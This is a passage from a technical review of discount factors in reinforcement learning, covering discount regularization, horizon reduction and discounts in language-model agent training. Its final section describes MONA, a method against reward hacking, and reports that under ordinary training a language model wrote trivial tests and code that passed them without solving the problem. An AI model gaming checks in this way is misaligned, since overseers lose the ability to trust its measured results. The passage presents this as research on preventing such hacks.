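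For instance, if Δ = 3φ − 2θ, training settles at θ = 1.5φ, and the formula gives 3/2. Multiplying this by the effect of θ on J shows how to change the weights. A similar formula applies to the discount. For a neural network, ∂Δ/∂θ is a very large matrix, so the program approximates its inverse with the first few terms of a series. It also runs only a fixed number of inner updates, so training may not have fully settled.

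Gupta and colleagues prove that a learned reward can correct certain biases in the learning algorithm, such as those that arise when it learns from another policy's data. But the reward in these proofs contains the value of each action under the current policy, and the discount factor is 0. This approach therefore has the same drawback as the original derivation, and the reward would also have to change whenever the policy does.

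They tested the method with helpful and harmful auxiliary rewards. In CartPole, the auxiliary reward encouraged the agent to copy either a good controller or a bad one. In MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, it rewarded either a known good strategy or merely high speed. The best possible score is 500 in CartPole and 1 in MountainCar.

| Method | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, speed only |
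|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward and discount | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Simple sum of both rewards | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Shaping with the hint | 9 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The simple sum does slightly better than the learned combination when the hint is good but fails when it is bad, while the learned combination works in all four cases. The guarantee for potential-based shaping applies only when the potential depends on the state alone, and three of these hints also depend on the action, so the shaping results are not evidence against the method in general. Shaping subtracts the hint for the current action. In CartPole, the good hint gives 5 for copying the controller and −1 for any other action, so the shaped reward penalizes copying.

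Even with a proper potential, shaping has a limited effect on a learner that keeps the full discount factor. Gupta and colleagues prove that shaping does not change the average policy-gradient update. The shaping terms along a trajectory cancel except for one that depends only on the current state, and this term has no effect on average, though it can make individual updates noisier. This helps explain why a guess of the optimal values is more useful when the discount factor is also lowered.

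The learned discount started at 0.99 and fell during training in all three small tasks, including a grid world. But the penalty on γ pushes it down anyway, and the comparisons do not separate the effect of the discount from that of the reward. In HalfCheetah, the one large task, Gupta and colleagues kept the discount fixed, and the learned reward helped an agent cope with an energy penalty four times the usual size. All the experiments together took about 15 years of single-threaded processor time, far more than it would take to try a few discounts in small tasks like these.

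### Rewards that tolerate a low discount

If higher discount factors are penalized, a reward is better when it works with a lower one. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) tested this idea directly in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*. They start with the designer's target policy and look for rewards that teach it quickly. They measure each reward by its subjective discount, the lowest discount factor from which the target policy remains optimal up to the task's discount factor. The learner always uses the task's discount factor, so the subjective discount is a property of the reward rather than the agent.

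Sowerby and colleagues drew about 10 million random rewards for a small grid with a goal and a lava pit. Only about 5,000 (0.05%) made the target policy optimal. They trained a Q-learning agent on each of these and counted how often its preferred action matched the target policy in 10,000 steps. The results varied widely, although a fully trained agent would behave the same way under all 5,000 rewards. Rewards with a low subjective discount reliably led to fast learning.

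Random search found rewards with subjective discounts as low as about 0.55. To go lower, Sowerby and colleagues found rewards with a linear program, which is possible because the values of a fixed policy are linear in the rewards. The program maximizes the smallest difference in value between the target action and any alternative, under both the task's discount and a chosen lower one, while keeping all rewards between −1 and 1. This brought the subjective discount down to nearly 0. The program's rewards were −0.0223 for a step, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for the lava, compared with the usual −0.04, 1 and −1. Over 100,000 steps, these rewards raised the number of correct preferences from 83,666 to 88,364.

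However, learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount. Sowerby and colleagues suggest that this may be due to an effect like the regularization Jiang and colleagues described, but they did not test this.

Their second task is a chain of 60 states with a goal at the far end and a discount of 0.95. They required δ to be at least 0.01 and compared several rewards. A penalty of 1 per step has a subjective discount of 0.9249, while a reward of 1 at the goal does not meet the requirement at any discount. Yet both rewards make the shortest route optimal at every discount above 0. With k steps to go, the goal reward is worth γᵏ and the penalties are worth −(1−γᵏ)/(1−γ). At γ = 0.95 the penalties' value equals 20γᵏ − 20, which differs from γᵏ only by a factor of 20 and a constant. The value 0.9249 is the discount at which γ⁵⁹, the smallest difference for the penalties, equals 0.01.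 The subjective discount therefore depends on the size of the rewards as well as on how far ahead the agent must look.

Reward size probably does not explain why agents learn faster from penalties, since van Seijen and colleagues found that multiplying all rewards by 100 hardly changed performance. The constant has a clearer effect. Q-learning usually starts with all its estimates at 0, but the true values with penalties are as low as −19. Actions the agent has tried soon look worse than those it has not, so it explores systematically. With a goal reward, every action looks the same until the agent finds the goal by chance.

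Intermediate rewards can speed up or slow down learning, and frequent rewards are not enough if they don't clearly distinguish the right action from the others. Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal every three states and changed the reward there from −1 to −0.7. The agent learned more slowly than with only a step penalty and a goal reward. Subgoal rewards that rose toward the goal lowered the subjective discount to 0.8232 and sped up learning. With a separate reward for every state, the linear program reached a subjective discount of 0.2128. Another reward that covered every state but left almost no difference in value between the actions performed much worse.

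### Shifting the reward or raising the discount

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) compares changing the reward with lengthening the horizon. The task, OneMax, is to find a hidden string of n bits when the only feedback is how many bits are correct. An evolutionary algorithm proposes strings, and the agent chooses how many to test in each round, aiming to test as few as possible overall. The agent's reward is the improvement in correct bits minus the number of strings tested in that round.

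A variant of DQN with γ = 0.99 did well for n = 50 but not for larger problems. For n = 100, a good policy takes about 150 rounds, longer than the effective horizon of 100. The agent also tended to settle on the smallest number of strings in every round. To fix this, the researchers tried raising the discount factor and subtracting a constant from every reward. A formula set the constant based on the rewards seen early in training. The table shows the average number of tests the best policy needed, divided by n.

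| Discount γ | n = 100, original reward | n = 100, shifted reward | n = 300, original reward | n = 300, shifted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.71 | 6.72 | 8.21 | 7.26 |
| 0.99 | 6.44 | 5.44 | 8.62 | 5.99 |
| 0.995 | 5.86 | 5.53 | 7.20 | 6.19 |
| 0.9998 | 5.51 | 5.61 | 6.13 | 6.37 |
| 1 | 5.50 | 5.63 | 6.03 | 6.28 |

Either remedy alone brought the agent close to the optimum, which is 5.31 for n = 100 and 5.75 for n = 300. The best policies were about equally good, but the shifted reward with a discount factor of 0.99 led to much steadier learning. It also did best on problems of up to 2,000 bits, though at that size it barely beat undiscounted learning with rewards divided by n.

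Using both remedies together worked less well than shifting the reward at γ = 0.99. In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant b from every reward lowers all values by b/(1−γ), so with b = 3 they fall by 300 at γ = 0.99 and by 15,000 at γ = 0.9998. The network's initial estimates are far above these values, which encourages exploration, but a larger gap takes longer to correct. The researchers suspected that the larger gap would destabilize learning, but the network's updates were also very large at γ = 0.99, where learning went well.

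The constant also changes the goal, because these episodes end when the agent finds the string. At γ = 1 and b = 3, an episode of 150 rounds adds a penalty of 450, almost as much as the penalty for the roughly 550 tests. The agent then has a reason to test more strings per round to finish in fewer rounds, which the designer does not want. At a lower γ, the penalties for distant rounds carry less weight.

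Raising the discount factor did not work reliably for PPO. It greatly increased the variation in returns, and PPO beat a known good policy derived from theory only on the smallest problem, with rewards divided by n. The researchers did not test the shifted reward with PPO.

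## Uneven data and the hidden prior in a lower discount, 2021 to 2024

A rewritten reward can restore what a low discount factor removes, but the same factor still applies to every action in every state, even though an agent's data rarely cover them equally. Designers of programs for mobile health, medicine and education often plan with a low or even zero discount factor because they have little data. Medical records, for example, may contain thousands of cases of the usual treatment and only a handful of an alternative. Between 2021 and 2024, Sarah Rathnam, Finale Doshi-Velez, Susan Murphy and colleagues showed that lowering the discount factor amounts to adding imaginary data, and that it adds the most where the agent already has plenty of real data.

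### Random jumps instead of a lower discount

Suppose an agent has estimated the transition probabilities T from data but does not fully trust them. It keeps the evaluation discount γ_eval, but it plans as if each step had a probability ε of taking it to a random state, with all N states equally likely. Writing V(s′) for the value of the best action in s′, its Bellman equation is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ_eval Σ_s′ [(1−ε) T(s′|s, a) + ε/N] V(s′)

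The random jumps add the same amount, εγ_eval times the average of V, to the value of every action in every state. As in the pessimistic planning of Hu and colleagues, this shared amount does not affect which action is best, so the choices are the same as in ordinary planning with the discount (1−ε)γ_eval. Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that planning with the random jumps and planning with the lower discount have the same optimal policy. Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 again corresponds to an ε of about 9%.

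The proof requires that the jumps leave R(s, a) unchanged, which they would not do if the reward depended on the next state. The task must also go on forever, because adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy in a task that can end, such as OneMax.

The two-state task of Grand-Clément and Petrik makes the equivalence easy to check. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or take a reward of −1 to move to a state that yields, say, 0.05 per step. With a discount of 0.99, moving is worth 3.95. With 0.9 it is worth −0.55, so the agent stays. If the agent instead plans with 0.99 and the random jumps, staying is worth 2.25 and moving 1.70, so the difference is again 0.55 in favor of staying. The random jumps make moving less worthwhile because the agent will sooner or later jump to the better state anyway, and may jump out of it after moving there.

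Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, extended the theorem to jumps with any distribution of destinations, provided that the distribution is the same for every state and action. An agent that expects random jumps to the best state would therefore follow the same policy as one that expects Hu and colleagues' jumps to the worst state. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves the worst-state case and treats it as a sign that this kind of protection against model errors has limited use.

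### Imaginary observations

Statisticians often deal with scarce data by adding a prior, which expresses what they believed before seeing the data. For transition probabilities, the usual choice is a Dirichlet prior, which works like a set of imaginary observations. If the agent has tried an action n times in some state, and the prior adds m imaginary tries spread evenly over all states, the resulting estimate gives the uniform distribution a weight of

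m/(n + m)

This is the same kind of mixture as the random jumps. Setting the weight equal to ε = (γ_eval − γ)/γ_eval, where γ is the lower discount, and solving for m gives

m = n(γ_eval − γ)/γ

The strength of the implied prior is therefore proportional to the number of real observations. The table compares a discount of 0.9 (γ_eval = 0.99) with a fixed prior of 10 imaginary observations.

| | Imaginary observations for a pair seen 10 times | Their weight | Imaginary observations for a pair seen 1,000 times | Their weight |
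|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower discount | 1 | 9.1% | 100 | 9.1% |
| Fixed prior | 10 | 50% | 10 | 1% |

The fixed prior mainly corrects the estimate for the rare pair. The lower discount shifts both estimates by the same fraction, even though the common pair's is far more reliable. Suppose the task has ten states and the action leads to one of them with probability 0.5. The typical error of the estimated probability is 0.158 for the rare pair, with 10 observations, and 0.016 for the common pair, with 1,000. Mixing in a 9.1% share of uniform transitions lowers the estimate by 0.036 on average but also makes it less noisy. The typical error falls slightly for the rare pair, to 0.148, but more than doubles for the common pair, to 0.039.

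A discount low enough to protect the agent from its least accurate estimates also distorts its most accurate ones. This fits Amit and colleagues' finding that, in value learning, the penalty from a lower discount is weakest for rarely visited states.

### The 2021 comparison

The same framework covers a third method, planning for an agent that sometimes acts at random. Arumugam and colleagues, who proposed it, suspected that random actions might simply be another way to shorten the horizon. If rewards depend only on the state, planning with a share ε of random actions means replacing the transitions of action a with

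(1−ε) T(s′|s, a) + ε · (average of T(s′|s, b) over all actions b)

The second part is the same for all actions in a state but differs between states. Because it is not constant, the method is not equivalent to a lower discount. States in which a random action could be disastrous lose value, so the agent avoids them.

Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez predicted that each method would suit a different task. They expected a uniform prior to do best in Interconnected Grid, where each action can lead to many of the ten states. They thought planning with random actions would suit Cliff Walk, where a fall gives a reward of -100 and any other step gives -1. They expected a lower discount to do best in Two Goals, a line with a reward of about 0.1 at one end and about 1 at the other.

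For each setting, they generated 5,000 datasets, typically with 15 trajectories of 10 steps, or 25 of 20 steps in Cliff Walk. When the recorded actions were random, the results matched the predictions, though less clearly in Interconnected Grid. When some of the actions came from the optimal policy, the ranking in Cliff Walk reversed. In Two Goals, none of the methods helped once enough of the data came from the optimal policy.

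Their theorem complicates the explanation, because a uniform prior and a lower discount are equivalent when every state-action pair has the same number of observations. The structure of the task alone therefore cannot make one better than the other. Any difference must come from unequal counts, which depend on both the task and how the designer collected the data.

They also expected the prior to do best on uneven data, followed by random actions and then the lower discount. To make the data uneven, they took more actions from the optimal policy or started all trajectories in the same few states. They found no clear pattern and called the result inconclusive. One possible reason is that they assumed a reward of 0.5 for any action missing from the data. Average rewards in Cliff Walk are never positive, so this assumption makes untried actions look better than tried ones. Uneven data leave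 more actions untried, and none of the three methods corrects their wrong rewards.

### A separate weight for each pair

Arumugam and colleagues had already suggested regularizing less in parts of a task where the model is more accurate. The 2023 paper gives a formula for doing so. For a single state-action pair with n observations, mixing in a share ε of uniform transitions gives an expected squared error of

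(1−ε)² A/n + ε² B, with A = Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a)[1 − T(s′|s, a)] and B = Σ_s′ [1/N − T(s′|s, a)]²

The first term is the noise that remains in the estimate, and the second is the bias from the uniform transitions. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

ε* = K/(K + n), with K = A/B

This has the same form as m/(n + m), so K is the ideal number of imaginary observations. It depends on how random the outcome of the action is, but not on how often the agent has tried it. In a task with ten states, the formula gives:

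| Where the action leads | K | Weight after 10 observations | Weight after 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always to the same state | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| To two states, equally often | 1.25 | 11% | 0.1% |
| To five states, equally often | 8 | 44% | 0.8% |
| To all ten states, equally often | Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

The designer doesn't know the true T, and substituting the observed frequencies can fail for the rarest pairs. After a single observation of a pair, the action appears always to lead to the state observed, so K is 0 and the formula gives no correction. In their experiments, Rathnam and colleagues instead drew many plausible versions of T, given the data, and chose the weight with the lowest average error. This leaves the designer no setting to tune, but drawing plausible versions of T requires its own prior.

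Giving each pair its own weight has a different effect from giving it its own discount. Suppose two actions lead to states worth 10, the average state is also worth 10, and γ_eval is 0.99. The weights are 50% for the action with little data and 1% for the familiar one. With random jumps, both actions are worth 9.9 plus their immediate reward. If the designer instead lowers each action's discount by the same percentages, their futures are worth about 5.0 and 9.8, and the agent avoids the unfamiliar action without any evidence against it.

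Wang and colleagues cite this line of work in arguing for discounts that vary from state to state. As a comparison for AdaGamma, they tried choosing the discounts by cross-validation, but the discounts fell to the permitted minimum of 0.9 in all three tasks. On the simulated humanoid, SAC scored 616 with the cross-validated discounts and 5,371 with a fixed discount.

### Small tasks and a cancer simulator

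Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) expanded the 2023 paper's experiments in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*. In one test, they gave every state-action pair the same number of observations, and the lower discount and the uniform prior produced identical losses, as the theorem requires. In the other tests on small tasks, they chose the states and actions in the data at random, so the counts differed only by chance. Such differences can still be large in small samples. If 20 pairs appear five times each on average, a few will probably appear at most twice and a few at least eight times.

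The tasks included the 10-state random tasks of Jiang and colleagues, a 4×4 grid, and Loop, in which nine states form two loops and the agent's choice has no effect half the time. In River Swim, a swimmer moves between six positions. Swimming left always works and leads to a small reward, while swimming right, against the current, often fails but leads to a larger one. The table gives the approximate range of average losses across all methods and settings, as plotted in the two papers.

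| Task | Range of losses | Fixed uniform prior compared with lower discount |
|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | 2.4 to 2.85 | Better |
| River Swim | 6 to 30 | Better |
| Loop | 5.7 to 6.0 | Better |
| 4×4 grid | 36.6 to 38.4 | Similar |
| Cancer simulator | 240 to 300 | Similar |

The separate weights did better than the lower discount on the small tasks, and came close to the best fixed prior or beat it. In Loop and the grid, however, the worst setting of any method was only about 5% worse than the best, so the choice of method hardly mattered there. The strongest evidence against the lower discount comes from River Swim.

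The cancer simulator is the most realistic of the five. It models the growth of a type of brain tumor, based on patient data, and each month the agent decides whether to give a chemotherapy drug. Rathnam and colleagues divided three tumor measurements and the drug concentration into four levels each, which gives 256 states. Many of these states must be rare, because the drug concentration depends on recent treatment and the tumor measurements change together. The lower discount did about as well as the fixed prior, although uneven data should put it at a disadvantage. This held even when the researchers varied the randomness and the frequency of treatment in the data. A badly chosen strength raised the loss for both methods. The separate weights came close to the lowest loss without any tuning.

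Rathnam and colleagues recommend their formula over cross-validation because small datasets leave too few observations to split. But they did not compare the two methods, and in Jiang and colleagues' 2015 experiments, cross-validation found nearly the best discount even with little data.

The kind of imaginary data can matter as much as the amount. In River Swim, a prior in which one action always moves the swimmer left and the other always right led to lower losses than either uniform transitions or a lower discount. But a designer who can write such a prior already knows most of the model. In another test, on a ring of ten states, the researchers varied how random and how similar the actions were. Uniform transitions and planning with random actions each did best where the transitions they added resembled the real ones.

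A more accurate model does not guarantee a better policy. In River Swim, an agent that overestimates its chance of moving right still heads for the larger reward, while a smaller underestimate can make it swim left. The formula for ε* accounts only for the size of such errors, not their direction. In 2021 the researchers had already found that models with lower squared error did not consistently lead to lower losses.

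### Learning without a model

The separate weights require the agent to count its observations and estimate a transition model, whereas a designer can lower the discount of almost any learning method. The 2024 paper therefore develops a version for agents that learn values directly. Its second theorem replaces the random jumps with a constant Q_reg in the learning target:

r + γ_eval[(1−ε) max_a′ Q(s′, a′) + εQ_reg]

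The constant again adds the same amount to every action, so the optimal policy is the same as for the discount (1−ε)γ_eval. This form of regularization pulls all estimates of future value toward one number, which is 0 in the case of a lower discount.

Rathnam and colleagues derived two formulas for setting ε separately for each pair, both of which minimize the squared error of the values. They tested the formulas with fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits value estimates to targets computed from recorded data. Both did worse than the model-based method, and even did worse than using a single ε for all pairs, partly because the formulas rely on the poor value estimates they are supposed to correct. But the losses remained higher than with the model-based methods even when the researchers supplied the true values.

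They suggest another cause. For example, suppose three actions are worth 2, 5 and 7, and the agent estimates them at 4, 9 and 11, which average 8. Each estimate can move toward 8 if this reduces its error. The estimates of 9 and 11 are too high, so both move to 8. The estimate of 4 is also too high, so it stays where it is, because raising it would increase its error. All three estimates are now at least as accurate as before, but the agent can no longer tell the best action from the second best.

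With more data in River Swim, the losses of the model-free methods approached those of the model-based ones, but by then the agent no longer needed regularization. A simpler approach from the 2023 paper worked better for an agent that learns while acting. It computes ε* with the model-based formula, and with probability ε* the agent updates its values as if it had jumped to a random state. These imaginary updates become rarer as observations accumulate. In many of the tasks, this modified Q-learning earned more reward than standard Q-learning.

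### Continuous positions

An agent with continuous states almost never visits the same state twice, so it cannot count observations. For this case, Rathnam and colleagues predict the next state from nearby observations and estimate the standard error of the prediction, which is larger where data are sparse. The weight on the random jumps is then

ε* = (standard error)² / [(standard error)² + (prediction − average destination of the jumps)²]

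In a version of River Swim with positions from 0 to 1, the average destination is 0.5. If the standard error is 0.1, a predicted position of 0.8 gets a weight of 10%, and a predicted position of 0.55 gets 80%. The formula gave a lower loss than any single discount, including the full evaluation discount of 0.99.

The task suits the method unusually well because, in this version, half of all attempts to swim upstream and a quarter of those to swim downstream take the swimmer to a random position. Uniform random jumps would fit less well in a task where actions lead only to nearby states.

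## Horizons in large training runs and language-model agents, 2018 to 2026

Rathnam and colleagues' corrections matter most when an agent has tried some actions only a few times. A large training run can supply billions of steps, and Jiang and colleagues' bounds imply that with this much data the best guidance discount approaches the evaluation discount. If scarce data were the only reason to shorten the horizon, doing so would not help in large runs.

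OpenAI reported in 2018 that it had raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 while training OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 the following year. The program made about 7.5 decisions per second, so its effective horizon grew from 500 decisions, or 67 seconds, to about 3,300, or seven and a half minutes. Games last about 45 minutes, and even at the higher discount factor a reward 45 minutes away kept only 0.2% of its weight. François-Lavet and colleagues had raised the discount factor for DQN in the same way, though only to 0.99. OpenAI's engineers found their schedule workable, but measuring its benefit would require a second run of the same size with γ fixed at 0.9997.

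### A billion recorded steps

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data solves the problem of long horizons. They trained offline agents on datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions, where 1 million is the usual size. In three of the four simulated tasks, a robot arm must either move eight cubes to given positions or solve a button puzzle called Lights Out, with 20 buttons in one task and 24 in another. In the fourth, a humanoid robot must walk through a giant maze. The datasets record scripted robots acting randomly, such as pressing buttons in any order, and the agent must learn from them to reach whatever goal it is given. The researchers gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images to exclude other difficulties.

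All agents used γ = 0.999 on these tasks. Standard methods improved little with more data. SAC+BC, a version of SAC that stays close to the recorded actions, solved 17% of the 20-button puzzles after training on 1 million transitions and 16% after training on 1 billion. It never solved the cube task. Networks with up to 591 million parameters, longer training and seven other changes did not fix this. The same methods generally improved with more data when the task had only two cubes or 16 buttons.

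Park and colleagues attribute the failure to errors that accumulate as one value estimate feeds into the next. One remedy is to use more real rewards in each target before relying on an estimate:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(n−1) r_{n−1} + γⁿ Q(s_n, a_n)

With γ = 0.999 and n = 50, the next estimate is multiplied by γ⁵⁰, or about 0.95. Errors of ε per update then add up to at most about 20ε, instead of 1,000ε with one-step targets. Each reward keeps the same weight, so the agent's goal doesn't change. However, the first n rewards come from the recorded actions, so the target is too low if those actions were poor.

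A small test task separates this build-up from other causes. In a "combination lock" of 256 to 4,096 states, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The reward is −1 per step, and γ = 1. The researchers compared DQN with one-step and 64-step targets, giving each the kind of data that suited it best. As the lock grew longer, the one-step agent's success rate fell faster. Both agents matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step agent's values were much further from the true ones, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little.

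The other remedy shortens the task the policy must learn. A high-level policy chooses a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead, and a low-level policy chooses the actions that lead there. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, draws 32 subgoals resembling those in the data and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It learns these values with multi-step targets, so it shortens both the chain of estimates and the policy's task. Double SHARSA also chooses each action by drawing candidates and picking the one with the highest estimated value. The table gives success rates in percent after training on 100 million transitions, with four runs per method.

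| Task | SAC+BC | SAC+BC with multi-step targets | Two-level imitation | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 26 | 36 | 22 |
| 20 buttons | 19 | 71 | 6 | 96 | 94 |
| 24 buttons | 14 | 21 | 4 | 64 | 72 |
| Humanoid maze | 36 | 91 | 27 | 53 | 68 |

Multi-step targets helped most on the smaller puzzle and in the maze. On the cube task they did nothing on their own, whereas subgoals raised the success rate of plain imitation from 0 to 26%. No method mastered all four tasks. More data sometimes hurt, as when SHARSA's success rate on the cube task fell from 36% to 21% after the dataset grew to a billion transitions.

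These remedies helped more as the amount of data grew, whereas Jiang and colleagues found that lower discounts helped less. On the 20-button puzzle, multi-step targets scored 0% with 1 million transitions, 40% with 10 million and 71% with 100 million, while one-step targets scored 17%, 19% and 19%. A likely reason is that a small dataset contains few of the possible 25-step sequences. The researchers also tuned each method on the largest dataset, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage on the smallest.

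So errors still accumulate with a thousand times more data, but this is not evidence for a lower γ. Park and colleagues did not try a lower γ on the four hard tasks, and a goal 1,000 steps away would keep only 0.004% of its weight at γ = 0.99.

### Long strides and three discounts

A study from October 2026 did vary the discount. Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, treat k steps as a single one that costs 1 and receives a single factor of γ. For a goal d steps away, a subgoal that brings the agent Δ steps closer is then better than the current state by

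γ^((d−Δ)/k) · (1 − γ^(Δ/k)) / (1−γ)

The first factor shrinks when the goal is far away, and the second shrinks when the stride k is long. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 25, the advantage for a goal 1,000 steps away is 0.001 with single steps and 0.93 with strides of 10. Network errors of 0.1 would obscure the first advantage but not the second. For a goal 50 steps away, the longer stride reduces the advantage from 17.3 to 2.4. The best stride is roughly d(1−γ), which makes the distance to the goal in strides about equal to the effective horizon.

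Their method, GITA, therefore learns values for many strides at once and trains one policy to choose subgoals, giving more influence to the strides that show the clearest progress. They ran it with three discounts on 13 maze tasks, with eight runs per task. These are the average success rates:

| Robot | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged ant (5 tasks) | 73% | 64% | 11% |
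| Humanoid (4 tasks) | 36% | 68% | 67% |
| Rolling ball (4 tasks) | 61% | 73% | 57% |
| All 13 tasks | 58% | 68% | 42% |

The best discount depends on the robot, but Dutenhefner and colleagues caution that changing the discount also changed which strides the agent saw in training. The average stride was 50 steps at γ = 0.98, 100 at 0.99 and 200 at 0.995. Some recordings for the ant and the ball are only 200 steps long, which cuts many of the longer strides short.

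The ant also failed at γ = 0.995 on tasks with recordings of 1,000 or 2,000 steps, so short recordings cannot be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is that the policy always used strides of 3 to 21 steps, while few training strides were that short at γ = 0.995. Only 10% were 21 steps or shorter, compared with 35% at γ = 0.98. A sweep that varied γ while keeping the distribution of strides fixed would show how much the discount itself contributes.

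The choice of discount also affects how GITA compares with OTA, an earlier method that uses one fixed stride per task. GITA averages 74% on the 13 mazes with the best discount for each task and 68% with γ = 0.99 throughout, while OTA averages 66%. Most of GITA's lead on these mazes depends on tuning the discount, although OTA's results also rely on a stride tuned for each task.

### Discounts in language-model training

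A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To train such a model with reinforcement learning, the designer must decide what counts as one step, and the meaning of the discount depends on that choice. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) describe three options in *GEM*, a collection of training environments for language-model agents.

If each token is a step, an episode can last thousands of steps, and usually only the finished answer earns a reward. With γ = 0.99, the first token of a 2,000-token answer would receive about two billionths of that reward, so successful training with token-level steps tends to set γ to 1. If each response is a step, a math question with a single answer is a contextual bandit, and γ has no effect. In a conversation with several turns, or a task in which the model calls tools, γ applies once per turn. If the entire interaction is one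 step, there is again no discount between turns.

GRPO, a common training method, works naturally with single answers. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and rates each by comparing it with the others:

advantage = (total reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of four attempts succeed and earn 1 each, the successes get an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. In a multi-turn task, every turn of a successful attempt gets the same +1, including wasted turns, and a success after 25 turns counts as much as one after 5. Rating single turns in the same way would require several continuations from every turn. With eight per turn, a five-turn task would need 8⁵, or 32,768, continuations.

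A designer can still multiply the final reward by γ once per turn before GRPO compares the attempts. This favors quick solutions but does not identify which turns were useful. Liu and colleagues note that earlier users of GRPO instead adjusted the maximum number of turns to make agents efficient. Their method calculates a discounted return for each turn, subtracts the average over all turns in the batch, and divides by the standard deviation. It works with any γ and with rewards at any turn.

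Liu and colleagues tested the discount factor on a guessing game with the language model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The model had to find a hidden number from 1 to 50 and was told after each guess whether the number was larger or smaller. Lower discount factors led to fewer turns and moved the model toward binary search, in which each guess halves the remaining range. Liu and colleagues give the optimum as log₂ 50, or about 5.6 turns, but binary search can hit the number early, so it needs 4.9 guesses on average and at most 6.

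A discount can also set the price of gathering information. Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, trained agents to operate phone apps, websites and similar environments. Simply telling agents to explore was not enough. On a set of Android tasks, it lowered performance in 8 of 12 combinations of model and training method. Their method therefore adds a reward that depends on how useful the agent's notes are for completing the task:

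exploration reward = max[ q(current notes), γ² q(notes plus the newly seen state) ]

Here q is a learned estimate of how well the notes fit a successful attempt. The factor γ² discounts for two steps, one to look and one to use what the agent saw. Hua and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.5 to 1.0 and chose 0.9. At 0.9 the new information must raise q by at least 23% to increase the reward, and at 0.5 it must quadruple q. At 1.0 any improvement is enough, so nothing discourages an agent from exploring after it knows what to do. Varying γ in this formula changes how strongly exploration is discouraged, not how far ahead the agent plans.

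### Charging for time and reducing error

In these studies, discounting can improve results for two unrelated reasons. It can make later rewards count for less, which changes the goal and would affect even a perfect learner. It can also reduce the errors that accumulate during learning, as discount regularization does, without changing the designer's goal. If a sweep reports only the best γ, readers can't tell how much each effect contributed.

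The guessing game is simple enough to separate γ's effect on the goal from its effect on learning. Suppose that only the correct guess earns a reward and the agent has plenty of turns. With γ = 1, guessing 1, 2, 3 and so on is worth as much as binary search, because both always succeed. With any γ between 0 and 1, binary search is best, since no other strategy finds more numbers within any given number of guesses. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.99 therefore changes the goal, but lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9 leaves the best strategy the same. If the second change also reduces the number of turns, the cause must lie in learning. One possible cause is that good and bad attempts differ more in value at the lower γ. A success on turn 5 is worth 1.2 times as much as one on turn 25 at γ = 0.99, and 8 times as much at γ = 0.9.

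An experimenter can test whether discounting acts as a time penalty by keeping γ at 1 and subtracting a small amount of reward for each turn. If this produces the same short solutions, the discount was acting as a time penalty. The experimenter should also report the success rate and the number of turns separately. A time penalty mainly reduces turns and may lower success on tasks that need many of them. An agent that learns with fewer errors can succeed more often even when turns aren't counted.

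Adding data is another check because it should make protection against errors less useful but leave a preference for speed unchanged. Comparing the learned values with the true ones, as Park and colleagues did for the combination lock, measures the errors directly. Multi-step targets can reduce those errors without changing γ. If an agent with γ = 1 and multi-step targets matches one with a lower γ, the designer can get the improvement without altering the goal.

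In the maze tasks of Dutenhefner and colleagues, the shortest route to a goal is best at every discount factor above 0, at least when movement is reliable. The large differences in their sweep therefore probably come from learning, including the change in strides, rather than from a different time preference.

### Short horizons against a flawed reward

Both explanations assume that the agent's reward expresses what the designer wants. In practice, an agent may earn high rewards in ways the designer would reject, which researchers call reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a short horizon to prevent hacks that take several steps. More data and better learning do not help against such hacks, and a more capable agent is more likely to find them.

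Their method, whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on its own immediate reward, which is equivalent to γ = 0. To keep the agent from becoming shortsighted, an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem useful for the future:

reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval

This resembles the rewritten rewards that let an agent plan with a low discount factor, but those add the true value of the next state. If the original reward is flawed, that value includes any reward a later hack would bring. The overseer's approval instead reflects what the overseer expects to be good, so the agent has no incentive to prepare a hack that would increase its reward later, even if the overseer could not have recognized the hack.

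Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods. The first two environments had two steps each and used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the programming task, the model first wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being correct but did not check how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and code that passed them without solving the problem. It got a high measured reward but did poorly on separate, good-quality tests. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward but wrote better code. The researchers ran each method ten times and told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such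 problems to improve much.

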